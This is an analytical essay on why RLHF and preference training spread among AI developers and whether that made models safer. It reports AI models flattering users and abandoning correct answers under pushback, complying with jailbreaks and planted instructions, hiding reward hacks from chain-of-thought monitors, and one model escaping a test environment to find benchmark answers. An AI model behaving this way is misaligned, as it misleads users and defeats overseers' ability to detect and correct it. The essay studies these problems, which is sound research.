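Real preference data is more mixed, but RLHF can turn a small majority into a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing reply scores log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points, more than the other. The best model under the RLHF objective multiplies the starting odds by

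exp( 0.2 / β )

where β is the weight of the divergence penalty. If the starting model agrees half the time and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the model agrees 88 percent of the time. With a β of 0.04, it agrees more than 99 percent of the time. Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

This can produce *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which annotators sometimes preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most earlier evidence as observational, because that evidence didn't separate the effects of a biased reward model from those of the algorithm.

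Length can grow in the same way. Raters often prefer answers that cover more, as OpenAI found with its summaries in 2020. If a reward model adds 0.1 points for every 100 words and β is 0.1, a reply that is 300 words longer becomes about 20 times more likely relative to the shorter one. Length is an especially easy way to increase reward because a model can nearly always add another paragraph.

A developer can acquire this preference for long replies without hiring anyone. The downloaded reward model in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments gave long replies higher scores, and any team that trains with such a model rewards length too. DPO can also favour long replies, so the Tülu 3 team used a version that corrects for length.

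Comparing average reply lengths across companies isn't enough to identify the cause of long replies, because length also depends heavily on how a request is worded. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded a request for a metaphor in five ways, the median reply length ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times that for the original wording. Some long answers are also better. A fair test would be to train one base model on the same comparisons with and without a correction for length, then ask people to judge replies of equal length.

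### Sycophancy across developers

Sycophancy appeared in models from every developer in the broadest recent test. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent messages about 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, to 102 models from 17 companies. Each decision came in two versions, with the user leaning towards a different option in each. A language model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning. Because the test used both leanings, a model that always favoured the same option would not have looked sycophantic.

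All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, with no significant trend from 2024 to 2026. In the study's experiment with 1,500 people, talking to a chatbot still brought participants with opposite leanings closer together. The chatbot's advice was slanted but contained enough useful information to offset the slant.

Harder tests show large differences between models. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user put pressure on eight models over five messages, for example by insisting on a claim without new evidence. Failure rates across 390 scenarios ranged from 26 percent, for xAI's Grok 4.6, to 64 percent. The table shows the failure rates of the four models that the team also tested with an instruction to be both accurate and warm.

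| Model | No special instruction | Accurate and warm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |

An instruction that stressed only accuracy reduced sycophancy even more, to 3.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4 percent for Gemini, but it also made the models' responses colder. Gemini failed to respond properly to the user's feelings or choices in 42 percent of the scenarios designed to test this, up from 5.5 percent. Much of a model's sycophancy therefore depends on instructions that a company can change in a day without retraining the model.

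These rates are higher than one should expect in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, if there was one. This made the test harder and probably put DeepSeek's model at a disadvantage.

Rankings also change with the task. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models with questions about images. On medical images, Gemini 3 Flash had a sycophancy rate of 26 percent, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and 76 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On questions about social stereotypes, Gemini and Claude were both at 0.9 percent, while GPT-5.4 mini was at 20 percent.

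Results can also vary within a single company. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. With this much variation, a shared method can explain at most a general tendency.

### Where sycophancy enters training

If raters' approval were the main cause, sycophancy should jump when preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* using three open projects, including SmolLM3, a small Hugging Face model. The table shows two of their three tests. One checked whether the model sided with a user's stated opinion, and the other checked whether it gave up a correct answer after the user objected.

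| Test and model | Base | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Sides with opinion: Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Sides with opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Gives up answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Gives up answer: Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
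| Gives up answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons across the three tests, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase late in training was 11.7 points, in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions. It came from training on verifiable rewards, a stage that uses no human raters.

This doesn't rule out preference training as a cause, because much of the instruction-tuning data came from closed assistants whose developers had already trained them on preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this influence. A new model could learn to flatter from ChatGPT's demonstrations before its own developer collects any comparisons. Repeating the training with demonstrations written only by people would help test this.

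Preference training played a larger role in another experiment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. Many of Olmo 3's training comparisons paired a strong model's reply with a weak model's, without judging the replies themselves. The trained model's sycophancy depended on how sycophantic the strong model was relative to the weak one. Sycophancy can thus pass through preference data even if no rater has rewarded it, much as traits can pass through unrelated text in subliminal learning.

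The studies partly disagree because they measure different behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. In the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

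For the first test, they measured how far a claim reduced the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one:

push = log( P(own answer) / P(suggested answer) ) without the claim − the same quantity with the claim

A claim that pushes a model toward another answer by 2 overturns a lead of 1 for its original answer, but not a lead of 3. Post-training made the models' leads about two to twenty times larger, so a finished assistant may change fewer answers than its base model even when a claim influences both equally.

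Every base model already responded to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Models gave in to objections mainly after post-training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had been least sure of. Tülu 3 gave in most after instruction tuning and less after DPO, while OLMo 2 gave in more after every stage.

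The base models tested by Yao and colleagues kept their answers when challenged far more often than those tested by Yang and colleagues. The difference may come from the objections, since Yao's team used a single short one and Yang's used up to four increasingly forceful ones. Both studies' main tests covered only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger assistants may behave differently. Both studies found that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, and that two developers using it can get opposite results.

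### Safeguards

Safeguards vary even more between developers that use similar methods. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their task.

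DeepSeek had trained the original R1 to be harmless using preference rewards, so we can infer little about how well a model will resist misuse from the fact that it went through that stage. But CAISI's comparison can't explain the gap. DeepSeek may have used less safety data, tested less against jailbreaks or given other goals higher priority. Results for one known jailbreak also don't measure how often a model refuses plain requests or how it handles a new attack. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, so it would be useful for other institutes to repeat the test.

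Tülu 3 provides better evidence about causes because its developers changed only the data. When they left out the safety examples, the same method produced a similarly capable model with much weaker safeguards, a difference that ordinary benchmarks would not reveal.

Training a model to imitate another assistant's replies can pass on some of that assistant's caution, as Gudibande and colleagues found with offensive text, but only if the copied conversations include examples of that caution. Further fine-tuning can weaken a downloaded model's refusals, so tests of the original release may not apply to the modified versions that people use.

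## Arguments over why the methods spread and whether that helped safety

Almost every developer now trains on preferences, yet their models' safeguards differ widely. The conclusion to draw from this depends on why developers adopted the methods. The methods may have spread because they made products better, because they were public and easy to copy, or because ChatGPT made them famous. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things about techniques that did not spread.

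| Explanation | A technique should fail to spread if |
|---|---|
| Better products | customers don't notice it, or it makes a model worse at work they pay for |
| Easy copying | its details are secret, or it needs scarce skill, data or computing power |
| ChatGPT's publicity | no famous product has shown that it works |

### Better products

The commercial explanation has three premises:

1. Post-training makes customers prefer a model.
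2. Developers can tell that it does.
3. Developers adopt what customers prefer.

The first premise has good evidence, since raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size. Later choices fit the third premise. JetBrains and Mistral left preference training out of models whose answers software could check, which we would expect if companies use it only where it is profitable.

The second premise is weaker. OpenAI published the InstructGPT results in March 2022, but few competitors apart from Anthropic and DeepMind seem to have acted on them before ChatGPT appeared in November. Commercial value also doesn't explain how the work began. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) writes that he began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017 for safety reasons, about three years before the company sold access to a language model.

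Preference training might also be commercially valuable because it prevents embarrassing answers. In the discussion below Christiano's post, one commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly compared with imitation but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on how well they can prevent bad answers. If so, companies have a commercial incentive to do some safety work. That incentive would be much more reliable for politeness than for resistance to skilled attackers, because customers notice insults but very few of them attempt jailbreaks.

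### Easy copying

DPO best supports this explanation. It was simple and took little compute, and Hugging Face, Meta and Alibaba had all used it within about 14 months of its publication.

RLHF itself is the best counterexample. By September 2019, OpenAI had published most of the pipeline for text, including code and some of the human labels, but few outsiders took it up in the next three years. A failed attempt described by Christiano helps explain the delay. In mid-2017, he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype on an older kind of language model, and the results were too poor to justify a larger version. A method can be public and affordable but of little use until base models are good enough to benefit from it.

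A simple, public technique may also improve too little on an existing one to replace it. SimPO is even simpler than DPO, but it performed better than DPO in some tests and worse in others.

### ChatGPT's publicity

One argument is that publicity spread the methods. Nearly all the techniques were in print before November 2022, and adoption widened soon afterwards, so on this view the main change was in how much companies believed an assistant could earn. Cottier likewise thought that publicity had sped up GPT-3's imitators, but was very uncertain how strongly it had influenced the leading developers.

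A few days before ChatGPT, OpenAI gave developers text-davinci-003, which it had also trained with RLHF. Some commenters on Christiano's post found the two about equally good, but only ChatGPT became famous, which suggests that some of its success came from packaging.

Publicity didn't determine which parts of the training process developers copied, though. Lambert recalls that even after seeing ChatGPT, many companies still thought instruction tuning was enough. DPO later spread without being tied to a famous product. GRPO fits the publicity argument better, since DeepSeek published it in February 2024 but most other developers adopted it only after R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

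Publicity seems to have persuaded companies to build assistants, customers gave them a reason to keep preference training, and cost influenced which algorithm they used, so I don't think any single factor explains these cases.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano has argued since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train the model to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people find it hard to judge complicated consequences and because a model might behave well only until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

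According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 objected that human judgments were too expensive to train on, and so had little interest in what would go wrong later. He wanted to remove that objection so that people would start on the harder problems. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback in the first project instead of simulating it, because the result would be more convincing.

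His case for the work runs roughly as follows:

1. More ambitious methods need the same parts as RLHF, above all a reward learned from an expensive judge. One is debate, in which models argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right.
2. Researchers who build the simple version learn how to build the harder ones, and find out which of the failures they feared are real.
3. Other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it had commercial value.
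4. Doing it early therefore gave safety research a head start and sped up AI very little.

Christiano made what he called a wild guess about how much his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI. He thought it put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He also rejects the idea that every improvement to RLHF counts as progress on alignment. In his view, each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

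Steps 2 and 3 are in tension. If others would soon have developed RLHF, the head start was short, which reduces both its benefits and its costs. Christiano acknowledged a related problem in the discussion below the post. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but his estimate of the necessary model size was off by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with small models. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, though it does not undermine his first step.

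### Whether RLHF sped up commercial AI

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed at least half of that to RLHF. He argued that the only other laboratory focused on capabilities to have built an RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI.

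Christiano answered that ChatGPT's base model was much stronger than the original GPT-3, and that training it on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought the public had underestimated language models and that GPT-4 would have corrected that within months.

Their disagreement narrowed when they discussed numbers. Habryka put yearly investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI 1 to 4 weeks closer, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both figures are guesses about the effect of the whole product, and RLHF was one part of it. Habryka also worried about the number of large companies that had joined the race, which these figures don't measure.

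In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took this as evidence that an assistant without RLHF was not a viable product, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. A third person pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, which earlier models without RLHF did not do, so careless training could be to blame.

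Published research partly supports both sides. Habryka's argument does not account for Sparrow, which DeepMind had trained on human preferences by September 2022. But one of Sparrow's senior authors, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on tuning language models. A 2019 study by Böhm and colleagues is better evidence that others would have developed the method, since it tested a similar approach, though only on news summaries.

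### Whether it hid deeper problems

Critics also argued that RLHF removes the visible symptoms of bad goals without changing the goals. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that they can make this failure easier to study by using a deliberately weak judge and checking the results with a stronger one. He thought that without RLHF, companies would have covered up the same symptoms with cruder fixes.

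Another commenter worried about side effects, such as that training a base model to be more polite also changes whatever it has connected with politeness, in ways nobody chose. Christiano answered that almost all such changes appear during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. The later measurements of Olmo 3 support him for the Think version, which lost most of its variety during instruction tuning, but the Instruct version lost a good deal more during DPO.

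Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this debate into a list. The 32 researchers called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could fix it, and fundamental if a full solution would need some other method. Careless raters are a tractable problem. These are among the fundamental ones:

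- People can't reliably judge difficult work. In one experiment, raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.
- Training rewards whatever people approve of, including confident mistakes.
- One reward model can't represent people who disagree. Raters in three of the main early projects agreed with one another or with researchers 63 to 77 percent of the time, and the usual method treats the rest as noise.
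- A model may learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards, if the two goals coincide during training.

The paper also gives a simple example of how comparisons can mislead. Suppose raters always value one type of reply, A, at 1. They value type B at 10 when they recognise its merits, which happens 40 percent of the time, and at 0 otherwise. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. A's score under the Bradley-Terry formula is therefore higher than B's by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. If the starting model writes each type half the time and the divergence penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best model under the RLHF objective writes A about 98 percent of the time.

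Christiano had expected several of the problems on this list, but Casper and colleagues differ from him in emphasis. They advise developers to combine several safety measures that fail in different ways, and warn that such measures may be hard to find because many weaknesses of RLHF are common to machine learning in general. They also asked companies to disclose more about their human feedback, but Chalkidis found in an audit that the leading developers later disclosed less.

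Verifiable rewards have since replaced human judges on some tasks, but models learn to exploit automatic checks too. Casper and colleagues classed the loss of variety as a "tractable" problem, but it was still severe in Olmo 3 more than two years later.

### Safety scores that measure ability

Whether the spread of these methods made AI safer also depends on the tests that developers use. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They took 26 chat models and

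1. collected each model's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics,
2. combined these into a single ability score, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models, and
3. calculated how closely the ranking by ability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark.

The match is a rank correlation. It is 100 percent when the two rankings are identical, about zero when they are unrelated, and −100 percent when one is the reverse of the other. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

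| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of chat replies | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between replies | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
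| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were much like two more ability tests. A company could raise both scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to. Models that knew moral norms better did not always act on them, since more capable models scored higher on ETHICS but were also more sycophantic.

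These correlations compare different models, so they don't show what fine-tuning does to any one of them. Zephyr's MT-Bench score rose when Hugging Face added DPO without changing the base model. Ren and colleagues make a related point about the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Across models it mostly tracks accuracy, but it may isolate confidence when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Their findings therefore count more against using leaderboards as evidence of safety than against using controlled experiments. Even so, a higher MT-Bench score means a judge liked the replies more, which has little to do with whether a model would refuse to help an attacker.

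Safety can also vary independently of ability, as it did when the Tülu 3 team left out its safety data. The link with sycophancy looks less consistent than it did in 2024, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in models released up to 2026.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If techniques spread when they are profitable, safety practices that bring in little money should spread slowly or not at all. Moonshot's handling of hacking risks is a recent test of this prediction. The company released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 outperformed all earlier open-weight models on offensive hacking tasks, and its safeguards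 did not stop it from helping with them.

Moonshot removed hacking material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks for its next model, K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
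| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only a sixth of the improvement over K3. General programming skill evidently carries over to hacking, which limits how much a developer can achieve by filtering data.

Filtering appears to have done little commercial harm. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot would have to publish the unfiltered model's score on the same test to show how much performance ordinary customers lost. The safety benefit may also be small, because attackers can download DeepSeek's model instead.

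According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The scores fit a narrower version of that aim, since the unfiltered model would have passed DeepSeek's and the released one did not. Moonshot also had other reasons for caution, because K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools in the week before the release, almost certainly too late to have prompted the change in training.

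OpenAI filtered training data for safety before Moonshot did. In the model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025, OpenAI reported removing hazardous biological material with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. Moonshot has not publicly linked its decision to OpenAI's. Both companies had a particular reason to filter an open-weight model's data, since a developer can't recall weights or monitor their use after people download them.

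### Leaving written reasoning alone

Developers read their models' written reasoning, also called "chain of thought" (CoT), to catch reward hacking, such as shortcuts that earn a high reward without completing the task. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that lightly penalising any mention of a shortcut in this reasoning made models more capable and better behaved, but under stronger pressure they learned to hide their intentions.

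Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called training on the signal that reveals misbehaviour "The Most Forbidden Technique". In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations urged developers in a joint paper to consider how their training choices affect the readability of models' reasoning. A developer who does not train on the reasoning gives up a quick gain to keep a way of detecting misbehaviour.

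Dragan and Popa (2026) describe Google's version of the policy in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Anca Dragan had co-written the paper by Casper and colleagues three years earlier, when she was at Berkeley. Google supported the policy with data from a small training run, unconnected with any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during training, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

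Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and, in line with the 26 percent rise, 126 at the end. Its reasoning would have mentioned about 89 of the hacks at first and 80 later. Someone who read only the reasoning would think hacking had fallen by a tenth, when the number of hacks it left unmentioned had grown from 11 to 46.

Google therefore has a practical reason for its policy, because a company that can't see its model cheating can't fix the product. This makes the policy less clearly a sacrifice for safety. A bigger commercial reward could still weaken the practice. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes the reaction. A developer that moved a model's reasoning out of the text could follow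 Google's rule exactly and still be unable to read that reasoning.

### Publishing the intended behaviour

A few developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. DeepMind published Sparrow's 23 rules in September 2022, and Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* followed in December. Anthropic published a constitution for its commercial assistant, Claude, in May 2023. A year later OpenAI published its Model Spec, which ranks the instructions a model may receive and describes how the model should handle conflicts between them. This order doesn't prove that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic.

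Being easy to copy does not seem to be enough for a practice to spread. Documents that set out a model's aims need no special computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released theirs for anyone to reuse. Yet Chalkidis found in 2025 that developers rarely explained who had chosen their models' aims or how to rank them.

Commercial motives explain why companies write standards for their models better than they explain why companies publish them. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data, OpenAI intended the Model Spec to guide the people who produce data for RLHF, and DeepSeek has its model judge replies against written criteria. A private document would serve these purposes equally well. Publishing the standards lets outsiders point out when a model breaks them, which is useful for safety but has little commercial benefit for the company.
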